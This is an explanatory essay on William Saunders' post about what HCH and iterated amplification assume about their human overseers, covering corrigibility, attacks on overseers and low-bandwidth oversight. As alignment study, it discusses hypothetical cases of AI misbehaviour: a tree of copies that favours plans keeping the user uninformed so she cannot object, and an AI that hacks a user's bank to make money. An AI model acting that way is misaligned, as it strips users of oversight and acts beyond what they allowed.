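# What HCH assumes about its humans: William Saunders' "HCH is not just Mechanical Turk"

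## What is HCH, and why does it matter who the human is?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, which is why the name contains itself. Paul Christiano described it in January 2016. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and is now executive director of the Alignment Research Center, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

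Christiano wanted to define precisely the judgment a person would reach after thinking a matter through as far as it could go. In an earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, he explained why such a definition would be useful. If a machine could compute the right answer to any question, it could compute the answer to "What should the machine do?" and then do that. He thought HCH was the best available definition, though he also said it had plenty of problems.

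In February 2019 William Saunders, another alignment researcher, pointed out that people can read the definition of HCH and picture the human differently. One reader might imagine an untrained worker hired online, another a table of prepared responses, and another a worker trained on a manual that safety researchers wrote. Saunders argued that the reasons for trusting the system depend on which of these one has in mind.

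### One question, many copies

*Humans Consulting HCH*, which Christiano reposted in November 2018, starts its definition of HCH with a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. So when Hugh types in a question, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself who also has a machine.

Suppose someone asks Hugh which of two designs for a public transit system is better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches how the question might be broken down. Hugh can't answer it in one sitting, so he asks three smaller questions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Each question goes to a separate copy of Hugh. The copy with the cost question splits it into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how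 to weigh money spent now against money spent later. The copy with the construction question asks for comparable projects and their prices. Further down, a copy who is asked only what one finished tram line cost looks up the figure and replies without consulting anyone.

Each copy then returns its answer to the copy that asked. The construction copy turns a handful of prices into an estimate, the cost copy adds the estimate to the other costs, and the first Hugh uses the three short answers he receives to pick a design. Splitting a question into subquestions whose answers can be combined is called decomposition.

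Combining the answers takes judgment as well as arithmetic. Christiano and his co-authors point out that someone has to decide how to compare different benefits and which risks are acceptable. In HCH that someone is always Hugh, and he brings his own values and habits each time he combines several answers into one.

### Where the recursion stops

Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, couldn't see how the process would ever finish. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must do the same, and so must the copy's copy. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail this way. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, he creates an endless chain of copies, none of which does any work.

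Vaniver's remedy was for Hugh to answer the questions he can and split up the rest. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that he could prove it if he had three lemmas, and ask for each one separately. The copy working on the first lemma might want three smaller lemmas, and the copy who gets the first of those proves it immediately. Copies can also report failure upwards, or pass along a record of how far a problem has already been divided. Kennaway restated the condition in general terms, saying that Hugh may only ask questions that are "smaller" than the one in front of him, on some ordering that can't descend forever.

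Chess is a clear example, which Christiano had used in *Implementing our considered judgment*. To find out whether white can win from a position, Hugh goes through white's possible moves and asks whether white wins after each one. A copy who receives a checkmate position reports the result. But positions can repeat, and if Hugh forgets this, a question can end up depending on itself. Any answer may then be consistent with the rules.

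That last possibility is worse than wasted effort. HCH requires J = R[J], meaning that the machine J gives the same answers Hugh gives when he can use J. If every chain of subquestions ends, the answers at the end determine all the others. If questions run in circles, many different machines can satisfy the equation, and some of them are bad. A commenter called cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano conceded that HCH has no unique definition in such cases, even for a given human, and said that designers would have to rule out the bad solutions.

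Kennaway also wrote that, even if the recursion ends, it only produces sooner what Hugh would have concluded unaided. But that is a considerable gain for a question that would take Hugh ten thousand lifetimes.

The definition doesn't require Hugh to use Vaniver's strategy or any other. His human policy determines how he splits questions, when he stops and what he does with a strange reply. This policy is the rule, written or not, that he follows to turn each input into subquestions or an answer. If his policy is poor, he may never finish the transit question, let alone answer it well.

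### From the tree to a trained model

Nobody can build HCH, since the number of copies grows exponentially with each level. Christiano's practical proposal is iterated amplification, a way of training an AI model to approximate what the tree would conclude. The person whose way of answering questions it copies and multiplies is the overseer. Reduced to essentials, it goes like this:

1. The overseer answers simple questions, and a model learns to imitate the answers.
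2. The overseer takes on harder questions by splitting them, handing the pieces to copies of the model and combining what comes back. This is amplification. The team is slower than the model alone but gives better answers.
3. Engineers train a model to produce the team's answers directly, without the splitting. This is distillation.
4. The overseer gets copies of the new model as assistants, and the cycle repeats.

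Each round in effect adds a level to the tree. After the first round, the model imitates a person; after the second, it imitates a person with assistants who imitate that person. Distillation loses some ability every time, and Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* explains that the method therefore makes progress only if amplification adds more than distillation loses. Christiano and colleagues note that in any one round, ten copies working together need only do slightly better than one. With unlimited computing power, one could skip distillation and run the whole tree, which is HCH. HCH serves as the model of what amplification could achieve in the limit.

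The method assumes that people can identify the smaller parts of a task and can do very small tasks directly, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states. Someone defending a computer network, for instance, could divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. One of the smallest tasks would be to judge whether a single line of a log file looks suspicious.

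The experiments that accompanied the proposal didn't test either assumption. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and used a hand-written program instead of a person to decompose them. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposing program per problem, while ordinary training used tens of millions of worked examples. This is decent evidence that the training loop is stable when the decomposition is flawless, but the researchers wrote that it shed no light on whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. The method's power is also still in doubt. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects the idea that any of the algorithms for iterated amplification (also abbreviated IDA) would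 work very well.

Saunders used HCH to split into two questions the problem of whether iterated amplification is safe. Is HCH safe? If it is, will the trained system approximate HCH in a way that is also safe?

The second question needs its own answer because the trained model doesn't have to reason as the tree does. Training discards the decomposition, and the model may reach the same answers by shortcuts that no copy of Hugh would recognise. An imitation of a perfectly safe HCH could therefore be unsafe. The first question concerns the tree of people, before any machine learning. If the tree would go wrong, a faithful imitation would too. Saunders' argument about the human bears on this first question.

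### What the tree has to preserve

For a long chain of delegation, the usual proposal is that "safe" should mean corrigible. A corrigible system tries to help its user while keeping the user informed and able to correct or stop it. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano deliberately used the word more broadly than others, who had often applied it to narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch. He wanted AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, fix his mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify what he wants and stay in effective control of his resources.

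Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example of how the tree can go wrong even if everyone in it means well. An operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes raising the number of views, and a second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, does its job by counting each view three times. Zhu expected such distortions to build up over a hundred layers of delegation, and thought the property worth preserving was corrigibility, meaning helpfulness combined with extreme caution about whether one is actually helping. For a copy of Hugh deep in the tree, that might mean replying "I can't tell what this is for" instead of making a confident guess.

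Christiano is optimistic because he expects small errors in a corrigible agent to shrink over time. A corrigible assistant with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would like the error corrected, so if it builds or trains a successor, it will try to make the successor more faithful. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble leads back to the path. Amplification can therefore tolerate a little drift in a system's values as it grows, as long as the drift never makes the system unwilling to accept correction.

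He called the argument "not at all formal", but according to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his entire programme if corrigibility proved unlearnable or fragile. For HCH, the claim also assumes that the tree starts inside the ravine. That depends on the first Hugh, since all the others are copies of him.

### Which human, and for how long?

Strictly speaking, HCH is a family of systems, which Rafael Harth described in a later comment on Christiano's post as having two settings, the human h and the time t that each copy has to think. Changing either one changes the answers at every node of the tree.

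Christiano had already considered humans for whom the process would work badly. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he wrote that a four-year-old with unlimited access to their own considered judgment would be no wiser about political economy and would still play terrible chess. An adult with a few seconds per question would also do poorly. He suspected that a capable adult with a few days is over some threshold, because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" and have time to use the answers. But he admitted that the four-year-old's failure is a reason to wonder whether the adult would succeed, since a wiser being might conclude that the process was fine but we weren't smart enough to carry it out.

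The commenter cousin_it asked for something more concrete. Let each person think for one day and send ten queries to the level below, and let there be ten levels in all. What is the hardest problem such a group could solve? Counting the person at the top as level one, the tree holds

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 people,

and so the same number of person-days, or about three million person-years.

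Christiano's reply began "Depends on the human". His rough guess was that the group could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. A pointer is a reference to another copy in the state that copy had reached. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied such schemes, describes how one copy can include a pointer to another in a message so that the recipient can ask that other copy follow-up questions.

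cousin_it was among them. One day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, he objected, and he asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano didn't answer in that thread.

The objection has force because three million person-years is a misleading total. A billion of the days belong to people on the lowest level, who have nobody to consult and must reply with whatever one person can work out in a day. The people above them each get one day to write ten questions and make sense of ten answers. Whatever the group learns about calculus can be kept only in the messages, or in copies that others can point to. How well it is kept depends on how clearly this particular person writes and whether they notice when an answer makes no sense.

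Christiano hoped that buildable versions of HCH, such as one in which a prediction algorithm stands in for the copies, would match the ability of the underlying algorithm and stay true to the human's judgment, at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". He also saw that a more guarded human makes the system less capable, though more likely to reflect that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could achieve both aims, and he didn't say how anyone would find or train such a person.

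## What did Saunders claim, and why might good intentions not be enough?

Saunders worked on OpenAI's alignment team from 2021 until he resigned in February 2024. He had previously worked at Google and Ought, according to METR, which evaluates AI models and later employed him. His 2019 post on HCH is under a thousand words, and most of it describes three ways to picture the person who answers the questions.

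### Three candidates for the human

In the Mechanical Turk scenario, named after Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, the human is a hired worker called Bob. He sees one question of reasonable length, thinks about it briefly, and either answers it or writes subquestions for other workers.

In the Lookup Table scenario, HCH looks up an entry in a table wherever it would otherwise consult a human. A research team led by Alice writes the table in advance. It contains 100 million queries that, the team claims, capture all human reasoning, along with the subquestions to ask for each query and some simple code to combine the answers.

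The Overseer's Manual scenario also involves Bob, but here Alice's team has written him a manual on how to split up questions corrigibly. He studies it and applies its rules while the team monitors his work. The team has also run many experiments with people like him, so it knows roughly what he will do with a given question. Saunders compares him to a translator. Nobody has the time or space to write out the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any such sentence on request. In the same way, Bob is a compressed version of a table too large to write down.

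| | Mechanical Turk | Lookup Table | Overseer's Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the "human"? | Bob, a hired worker | A table of 100 million prepared responses | Bob, after training |
| What do they know? | The question, and whatever Bob happens to know | Only what Alice's team wrote into the entries | The question, and the team's manual |
| What does "Is HCH corrigible?" become? | Does Bob's corrigibility carry over to the whole system? | Did the team design rules that reason corrigibly? | By implication: did the team prepare Bob to reason corrigibly, and does it know how he will behave? |
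| What is the safety said to rest on? | Bob's good intentions, his human way of reasoning, and messages that others can monitor | The team's safety knowledge, proofs and demonstrations | The same, plus the team's model of Bob |

Saunders claims that the Mechanical Turk picture is an "incomplete" account of why one might hope HCH is safe. He allows that a system built from people like Bob might be safer than a computation with no humans in it. When a commenter asked whether he thought the appeal to human-like reasoning was wrong, he answered that it might help but was insufficient without a broader explanation of why the whole computation would be safe.

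Saunders found it hard to trust that the system would keep working as it grew. He feared that it would at some point hand over control, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe computational process. For instance, a worker who can't answer a hard forecasting question might write a program that searches for the best-scoring answer, then pass on its output without understanding it.

Saunders thinks the work Alice's team does beforehand could prevent this, "if done right". He says it's an open question how much attention to AI safety that work must include, and he doesn't say that a manual would be enough. A bad manual would presumably give every copy of Bob the same bad habit. He asks readers only to keep the two designed scenarios in mind when they consider whether HCH might be safe.

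The post says little about how well-meaning workers would go wrong. Most of the reasoning is in discussions from the year before, when Christiano, Saunders and Wei Dai (a persistent critic of Christiano's scheme) tried to work out what the overseer was supposed to do.

### A harmless-looking decomposition

Christiano had already raised two worries about groups whose members are all corrigible. One was that such a group would keep reusing whatever patterns of behaviour seemed to work. This could favour patterns that spread well, and some of those might come to act like agents with their own goals. He thought methods for making groups more reliable and secure could probably deal with this.

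His other worry was a mistake that any helpful worker might make. Suppose a copy of Bob has to decide what to do for a user. He asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of her values. Then he asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" and passes on the answer. Christiano said that these questions produce incorrigible behaviour, even though both sound considerate.

The description of the user's values is bound to be imperfect. Call her real values V and the description V*. The copies asked for the best behaviour look for whatever scores highest on V*. If V* omits something she cares about, they have no reason to protect it and will sacrifice it for a tiny gain on V*. The harder they search, the more likely they are to find a plan that scores very well on V* and badly on V.

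The problem is worse if the user would object to the plan. Her objection would change the plan and so lower its score on V*. A plan that keeps her from finding out can therefore score higher than one that informs her. Saunders spelled out this step in a comment on Wei Dai (2018), *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* If everyone in the tree just answers the question as written, the tree can favor such a plan without anyone wanting to deceive her.

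Saunders asked whether the decomposition might be acceptable if the copies used equally good models of the user for both questions, or if they optimised only mildly. Christiano replied that even a very good model and very mild optimisation wouldn't make the question about the best behaviour robustly corrigible, because "It's just not a good question to be asking."

He suggested that the copy should instead state his best guess about the user's values and ask "what should I do?" This sounds like a trivial change, but it gives the copy a reason to check. Take an assistant who is 80% sure that the user wants some old files deleted. Say that deleting them is worth 10 points if she does and −50 if she doesn't, and that asking her costs 1 point. (The numbers are only for illustration.) If the assistant treats the guess as a fact, deleting scores 10 and asking first scores 9, so the files go. If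 the assistant treats it as a guess, the sums are:

- Delete now: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2
- Ask first: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7

Economists use the term "value of information" for what the assistant gains by asking. Christiano argued that the best policy according to a fixed set of values doesn't account for this gain, while a sensible answer to "what should I do?" does.

He added that besides having some uncertainty written into the description, the copies have to represent that these are supposed to be *her* values. Otherwise they have no reason to treat what she says as evidence. They also have to watch their own planning. A copy who works backwards from a goal and reaches the step of making sure the "meddlesome human" can't interfere should notice that the step is bad. Christiano applied this even to making the user some toast, where everyone in the tree should ask for the fastest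 corrigible way, or for the pros and cons along with the method, rather than just the fastest way.

An ordinary worker might not do all this unprompted. At least ten months before Saunders' post, Christiano, who invented HCH, already thought that good intentions were not enough. He wrote that avoiding the mistake "clearly requires the human operator to do something other than just 'being sensible'". The human has to understand which kinds of optimisation lead to incorrigible behaviour. Christiano could imagine a sufficiently paranoid person managing this at the time, but he was hopeful mainly because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory.

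The help wasn't ready yet, though. Christiano admitted in the same discussion that he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible. He also said that his original example was sloppy, because the two questions work for predicting which action the user would judge best and go wrong only as a way to decide what to do. Wei Dai and Saunders had both misunderstood the example, and Wei Dai guessed that over 80% of readers had too. If two people who had studied the scheme closely could misread its inventor on exactly this mistake, Alice can't assume that Bob will understand the instructions in the manual. She would have to watch what he does with them, which may be why Saunders has her team run so many experiments.

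### Can aligned people make an unaligned system?

Christiano wrote in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. By "aligned" he meant trying to do what the user wants. Wei Dai found this use confusing, and asked why we should call a person aligned if that person, left to think for long enough, would make the same mistake as the organisation. Christiano answered that a long computation he sets up can be unaligned even though he is aligned, for the same reason that the organisation can. He hoped to show that alignment survives each round of amplification, but said that this isn't automatically guaranteed and that the argument for it isn't trivial.

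Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's approach, pressed the same point. Christiano replied that he was optimistic for a different reason, which was that nothing in the process pushes the system towards being unaligned. That is a reasonable reply to the fear that bad behaviour will appear without a cause, but it is a weaker reply to the pair of questions about the user's values, because there the copies themselves push the system towards being unaligned.

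In a comment on Yudkowsky's critique, Saunders wrote that the individuals' good intentions mean only that nobody is actively trying to sabotage the system. He argued that the alignment of the whole system comes from having thought carefully, in advance, about how the individuals should act.

Saunders gave his view of what this thinking might achieve in a debate over an example from Wei Dai. In the example, an AI is asked to make money and hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that she would think this wrong. Christiano considered this a failure of competence, not corrigibility, unless the AI hid the hack to avoid correction. Saunders thought that the AI had optimised a rough model of the user's morals too hard. He argued that it could avoid this without understanding her in detail, as long as it knew that optimising an approximate goal can end badly and that it could ask her questions.

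People can teach this. Saunders therefore proposed testing whether a community of AI researchers, with a long time to think, could train a person so that the person and their assistants would notice an ambiguity in a request. This would replace the test of whether someone with 15 minutes would notice it. He agreed that such training looked hard and might fail. His test is essentially the Overseer's Manual scenario, though he didn't use that name for it.

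### Attacks

Christiano was also concerned about inputs that would make Bob stop trying to help. He called a sequence of messages an attack if it causes an otherwise cooperative agent to stop cooperating. Saunders' examples are a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, and the human equivalent of an adversarial example, meaning an input built to exploit a quirk in how someone processes information.

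Christiano distinguished attacks from occasional lapses. He imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In the tree of 1.1 billion people described earlier, roughly 1,100 would be having such a day. These lapses are independent of one another, so if several copies work on each question, it is very unlikely that more than one has gone bad, and the rest can outvote him. Voting doesn't protect against an attack, because an argument that would turn one copy of a person would turn every copy that saw it.

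Attacks can also spread, because a corrupted copy of Bob can put the argument that corrupted him into an answer or subquestion that other copies read. The argument may have entered the tree with the user's original question, or a copy may have stumbled on it while thinking. Both are more likely in a bigger tree, and Bob's sincerity at the start of the day doesn't prevent either.

Saunders' *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (April 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer by their exposure to input. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, may read as much of the input as time allows, and mainly has to be trying to help. This overseer is close to Bob in the Mechanical Turk scenario. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a limited set, and this limit applies to replies to subquestions as well as to the original question. They must pass anything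 longer on to other copies without looking at it.

Saunders understood Christiano to believe that high-bandwidth overseers were vulnerable enough that they would probably become misaligned after some number of rounds of amplification. The proposed solution was low-bandwidth oversight.

### Why small questions might be safer

Christiano hoped that a group could break any dangerous message into pieces too simple to be dangerous. Suppose the simplest message that can corrupt one person has complexity 50, on some scale, and the group can divide every question until each person sees only pieces below 50. Then no single person sees an attack, and corrupting the group takes a more complex message than corrupting one person. If each member of a new group is itself such a group, the required complexity rises again. Christiano hoped to continue until every possible attack was too complex for an attacker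 to produce.

For this he needed a measure of complexity, and he proposed one based on how likely a question is to come up. Imagine that he picks questions at random, by any method that isn't actively evil. If μ(Q) is the probability that he picks question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so that rare questions count as complex. Half of the time, he supposes, he picks a question by imagining some larger question and taking one of its N subquestions. A subquestion such as "When did this happen?" can come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Each possible parent adds to its probability. If S is the total probability of all the parents, the probability of the subquestion is at least S/2N. The subquestion is therefore simpler than the question it came from as long as that question accounts for less than 1/2N of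 S.

In other words, splitting works if nobody could easily guess the original question from a subquestion. With 16 subquestions the threshold is 1/32, so each one has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected researchers to find a better one. Even so, the derivation shows that Bob has to throw away context each time he writes a subquestion, while a conscientious worker would normally want to supply more.

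How simple is simple enough? Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions, or 100 million, to contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These were intuitions, although he thought that people could search a set of the smaller size by testing. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders translated the numbers into the amount that one overseer could see at a time:

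| Type of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English fits more words into the same number of bits than arbitrary phrases do, because each word makes the next one easier to predict. Even so, the overseer at the safe end of the range sees only one short sentence.

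Christiano gave his figures for a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had been briefed on every issue that he and others could think of. His confidence about 10⁸ therefore assumes some of the preparation that the Mechanical Turk scenario leaves out.

Readers of the April 2018 post looked for ways to keep some of the freedom of high-bandwidth oversight. One suggested using a high-bandwidth tree only to design the low-bandwidth overseer. A tree of 10²⁰ people might be very likely to meet an attack, while a tree of 10¹⁵ might avoid one and still be large enough to do the design work. A commenter objected that a corrupted tree could hide the attack in its design and corrupt the people who checked it.

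Rohin Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, a digest of alignment research, found it much less clear that an overseer restricted to reading a sentence or two could reach high levels of capability.

Limiting overseers to small inputs also doesn't prevent the harmless-looking decomposition. The questions "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" are five and eight words long, so both fit within the ten words of ordinary English that an overseer may see at the safe end. Neither is an attack, and an overseer who has never heard of the problem will pass them along in good faith.

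### When the human could be a table

Saunders pointed out in the April 2018 post that limiting what the overseer can see makes it possible to replace the person with a table of responses. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, one can give the overseer each of them in turn and write down the response. In HCH the replacement loses nothing essential, because each copy starts with no memory of earlier questions. At one minute per entry, a thousand people working full time could fill in a table of 10⁸ responses in under a year.

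Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do some task, however many times the system consults it, should doubt equally that a low-bandwidth overseer could. Picturing a person in the role only makes it seem that the system has common sense.

The Lookup Table scenario of 2019 looks like this overseer written out in full. Saunders doesn't explain there why Alice's team writes 100 million queries, but 100 million is 10⁸, the number Christiano felt safe with. The table was more than a debating device, since Christiano thought that, if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit core of reasoning that researchers understood, and a 50% chance it would use a messy one learned from humans.

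Attacks are harder to rule out in the Overseer's Manual scenario. Bob is only there because the table would be too large to write down, so he presumably handles many more than the 100 million inputs that Christiano's intuition covers. To rule out attacks on Bob, Alice's team would have to rely on its understanding of how he behaves.

Saunders had already made much of the 2019 argument in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, when he discussed how to weigh the evidence. He warned against a kind of double counting, in which a reader pictures helpful people with plenty of time, finds the scheme plausible, and then adds Christiano's confidence that it can work. But Christiano's confidence was mostly about low-bandwidth oversight, which requires researchers to do far more in advance. They need a way of splitting tasks that is both capable and corrigible, a clearer definition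 of "corrigible", and an explicit method for handling philosophical questions. Working this out left Saunders more nervous about the approach than before.

When Shah summarised the later post in his newsletter in February 2019, he called the human policy a "free parameter" of HCH, a setting that someone has to choose. He strongly agreed that a better policy could make the system significantly safer, and he thought a trained overseer was distinctly more likely to be safe than a well-motivated but untrained worker. He wrote that this mattered especially for HCH and iterated amplification because they depend on good human overseers, "at least initially".

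## If the procedure makes the system safe, what is the human for?

Wei Dai replied to Saunders' post that the Lookup Table and Overseer's Manual scenarios seem to give up something that some people had liked about Christiano's approach, which is that it might cope with problems nobody foresaw. Dai quoted Daniel Dewey, who had compared the approach with highly reliable agent design, a formal research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that requires researchers to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. Dewey thought Christiano's approach was much more likely to survive a missed problem, since the system would learn to reason in ways that people endorse. Dai asked whether researchers would have to solve everything in advance after all if the overseer is a table, or a person who merely unpacks one.

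### Spare entries and typing errors

Saunders answered, "Yeah, to some extent." With a table, the team would need a way to resolve every mistake, which could take a lot of resources. He still thought the job might be easier than MIRI's, because he expected the formal programme to produce something short, while a table can be enormous and has room for extra protection. The team could automatically add misspelt versions of every question, or a thousand sanity checks to flag that something may be going wrong. In the Overseer's Manual scenario, Bob adds some protection himself, because he can understand a misspelt question that isn't in any table.

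A question of 50 letters has 50 × 25 = 1,250 misspellings with one wrong letter, so including them all would expand a table of 100 million questions to about 125 billion entries. A computer could handle that easily, but Saunders wanted only the typos that don't change the meaning, and "Is the valve now open?" is one letter away from "Is the valve not open?" Someone has to separate the harmless typos from the others, and Bob, who can see that a question about a valve looks odd, is better placed to do it than a program that swaps letters.

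Typos are also mistakes the team has already thought of, while Dewey was concerned with those it hasn't. If everyone on Alice's team has the same wrong idea about what users want, their thousand sanity checks will probably contain it too. Saunders accepted that the team would need processes it believed could correct any way the reasoning might go wrong, which he called "still tricky to get right". Bob has a better chance of catching mistakes nobody anticipated, but Saunders noted that under low-bandwidth oversight Bob sees too little to notice much.

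### Skills that people can't explain

Dai had approached the same difficulty from the other direction in April 2018. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* he asked what a person loses by seeing a task only in small pieces, using Christiano's example of translation. A translator's skill is stored in the connections of her brain, and she can't examine it by introspection. She can use it only on the kind of input she learned it from, which is whole sentences in context, so much of it is useless when she is given only a fragment.

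Dai thought that helping a user corrigibly was the same sort of skill. By his own description, he builds a picture of the user from what he knows about her and about people in general, and uses it to work out what she means. Then he looks for an action that balances her request against her values and, above all, keeps her in control. He couldn't explain how he does most of this. He expected that an overseer who learns it only in small chunks would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities, since spotting an ambiguity takes a good grasp of the language.

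Christiano knew that splitting tasks loses abilities but proposed splitting them anyway. He described the result as an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. The system could regain some of the lost abilities by learning from the outside world, including human experts. Dai objected that the small copies would contribute little except the ability to follow literal instructions, so he didn't see the advantage over ordinary machine learning. He also objected that asking outside experts brings back the original dilemma, because long exchanges risk corrupting the expert and short ones don't convey the knowledge.

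Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. Part of the disagreement was over the word "corrigible". Dai had assumed that a corrigible system must understand its user about as well as a person would, while Christiano meant a system that helps to the best of its abilities, however modest. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that would avoid incorrigible optimisation from the start and get better at understanding users as amplification went on. He wasn't optimistic about finding one that already understood them well.

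This somewhat weakens the claim in Dai's title, since a literal-minded system can still be corrigible in Christiano's sense. But corrigibility doesn't make the system useful. Dai pointed out that until its understanding improved, it would have to refuse everything except mechanical tasks or keep making mistakes like the bank hack. Neither of them could settle by argument whether a core like the one Christiano wanted exists, and Dai said he would like to see experiments.

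### "Human transistors"

Saunders replied to Dai that the missing skill could be supplied beforehand. An overseer may see few words and have little time, he argued, but researchers can spend as long as they like on preparation. He proposed that a community of AI researchers train the overseer. He also suggested an "overseer's manual", a phrase he used again in his post ten months later. The manual would contain a checklist for behaving corrigibly and extensive thinking about how people could misinterpret a request once it had been split into pieces. Before anyone started work, the team would also look for queries that caused trainees to make mistakes. Saunders considered this preparation safe because people would do it under normal circumstances.

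Dai replied that it sounded as hard as writing a program to model users and detect errors in its own model. The overseers couldn't use their natural feel for other people on such small inputs, so they would carry out mechanical steps as "human transistors". If researchers can specify the steps, why not program a computer to do them?

Christiano gave two reasons. First, researchers might be able to write a program that works but is far too slow, for instance one that takes exponential time, and amplification could turn it into something competitive. Second, even a person who sees only small inputs can express much more than hand-written code. He thought the first reason mattered more, but Dai immediately pointed out that starting from a slow program doesn't require a human overseer, and that any other way of approximating the program would do as well.

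Christiano agreed, though he knew of no other method that could compete with the strongest machine learning. An explicit algorithm would then do the overseer's job, which he expected in about half of the cases where amplification works. He said he would be much more supportive of MIRI if he thought it was making good progress towards such an algorithm, but he thought most of its work was on the wrong problems for this purpose. In 2019 Dai objected that Saunders' view meant a return to formal research, which Christiano had already accepted for about half of the cases where he hoped amplification would work.

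### What a person can add to a small question

The other half depends on the second reason, that people can express more than code. Saunders argued that giving a person instructions in ordinary language is much easier than writing a formal algorithm, although the result is harder to verify. The training might also need to cover only the actions to avoid. For example, an untrained assistant might want to make predictions with the universal prior, a mathematical recipe that weighs every possible computer program. After the team shows him an essay on how this could go wrong, he knows not to do it, and he can use his own judgment for the rest of the job.

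Dai asked for an example of an instruction that would be hard to turn into a program. In Saunders' example, a person sees one word of a sentence, with the rest hidden, and must send out a question for each meaning the word might have. A computer with a dictionary could do this, but in a world without dictionaries, preparing a person for the task would take much less effort than writing a dictionary. Dai was unimpressed, since dictionaries exist and aren't very expensive to make. Christiano answered that the task could instead use grammatical phrases of up to ten words, and no dictionary lists the meanings of those.

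He also described a question that a person could usefully answer from a very small input. If asked for facts that relate humans, age and the ocean, a copy might reply that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. Unlike a transistor, the copy can draw on a lifetime of ordinary knowledge, and nobody on Alice's team had to think of the fact first. This seems the best answer to Dai's charge, but it doesn't cover knowledge that can't fit into a small question, which is what Dai was worried about.

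Dai asked Christiano to break down a sentence with a subtle ambiguity, to see how the pieces would fit together. In the sentence, "some of the undisciplined children" in a man's class "couldn't sit still" for more than a few seconds. Christiano described the following method.

1. Divide the list of words in two at every possible point. Dai's sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 ways to do it.
2. For each division, ask other copies what the two halves could mean and how plausible each meaning is. They divide their halves in the same way.
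3. Take every pair of meanings, one from each half, and ask what the combination could mean and how plausible it is.

The most promising division puts the break after "class". The copies can then work out the plain reading, that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still. Dai had a second reading in mind, which Christiano took to be that the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano said the tree would have to go much deeper to find that one. It might need to search a very large database of sentences, or look deliberately for nearby meanings that a writer could have confused with this one.

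Dai had found the second reading by being a competent reader, but the tree has to reconstruct it through a long procedure that uses linguistic knowledge most competent readers don't have. Dai also pointed out that machine learning could already learn to translate, while he knew of no system that had learned to apply linguistics to translate. If amplification has to learn a harder skill to gain an easier one, he argued, it may fall behind ordinary training. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on the method.

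### Learning from mistakes nobody foresaw

Learning from mistakes, as people do on the job, would be one way to recover the robustness that Dewey liked, but Dai doubted that the tree could do it. When a neural network mistranslates a sentence, its training procedure works backwards and adjusts the parts that contributed to the error. In the tree, the human stays the same, and it isn't obvious which of a vast number of small steps was at fault. If the human lacks a concept, every copy lacks it too, and Saunders conceded that asking several copies wouldn't fix that.

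Saunders suggested tracing the error instead. Suppose the system is acting in a room with a vase, and nobody has told it that vases break. One copy looks up the vase in a shared database, finds nothing and carries on, and the vase breaks. The tree then works back from the bad result, identifying at each step what information would have led to a better decision, and records that vases are breakable. The next time the copy looks up the vase, it finds the entry and takes care. Saunders thought one pass backwards would take about as much work as the original computation, though several passes might be needed.

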